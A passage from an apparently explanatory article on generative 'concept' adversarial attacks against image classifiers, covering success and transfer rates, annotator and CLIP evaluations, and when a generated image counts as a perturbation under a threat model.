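Part of the success comes from choosing among ten candidates. With only one, the concept attack succeeded 81.4% of the time and the single-image attack 26%, so the broader distribution still had an advantage. Transfer to other classifiers was much weaker. The target class rarely came first, so Zhang and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if the target was among the classifier's top 100 classes out of 1,000. By this lenient measure, the aggressive version succeeded 20% to 63% of the time on the networks they tested.

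Five annotators recognized the object more often in the concept images than in those from the single-image attack, but the concept images had lower CLIP similarity to the originals. The annotators were told to accept added or missing accessories if the item was essentially the same, so they rated whether the object was the same, whereas the CLIP score also reflects changes in background and pose. The ratings are evidence that the concept images keep the object's identity, but anyone with the original could see that the picture had changed.

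### When an output still counts as a perturbation

An attacked image is a perturbation of a particular original if the threat model specifies that original and limits the distance between the two. DPAC could meet this condition, because the same random noise produces both a steered and an unsteered image. Researchers could limit the LPIPS distance between them and ask people whether both show the same class. FID on the pooled images neither matches each steered image to an original nor limits the distance between them. Lee and colleagues note that the steered image shifts away from its unsteered counterpart when the steering strength is high.

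The output of a concept attack is a perturbation of the object's set of pictures if the attacker can choose which picture to submit. A seller who uploads a photograph of a shoe has that choice, and a new angle or background raises no suspicion. Someone who intercepts a photograph on its way to a classifier lacks it if the recipient can compare the photograph with the original. Zhang and colleagues note that users can restrict the set, for example by fixing the background and viewpoint, but that a set that is too narrow contains fewer images that fool the classifier.

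In either case, the true label has to come from a source other than the attacked classifier. If people agree that a generated "goldfish" is a shark, a classifier that labels it "shark" is correct, no matter how small the FID is.
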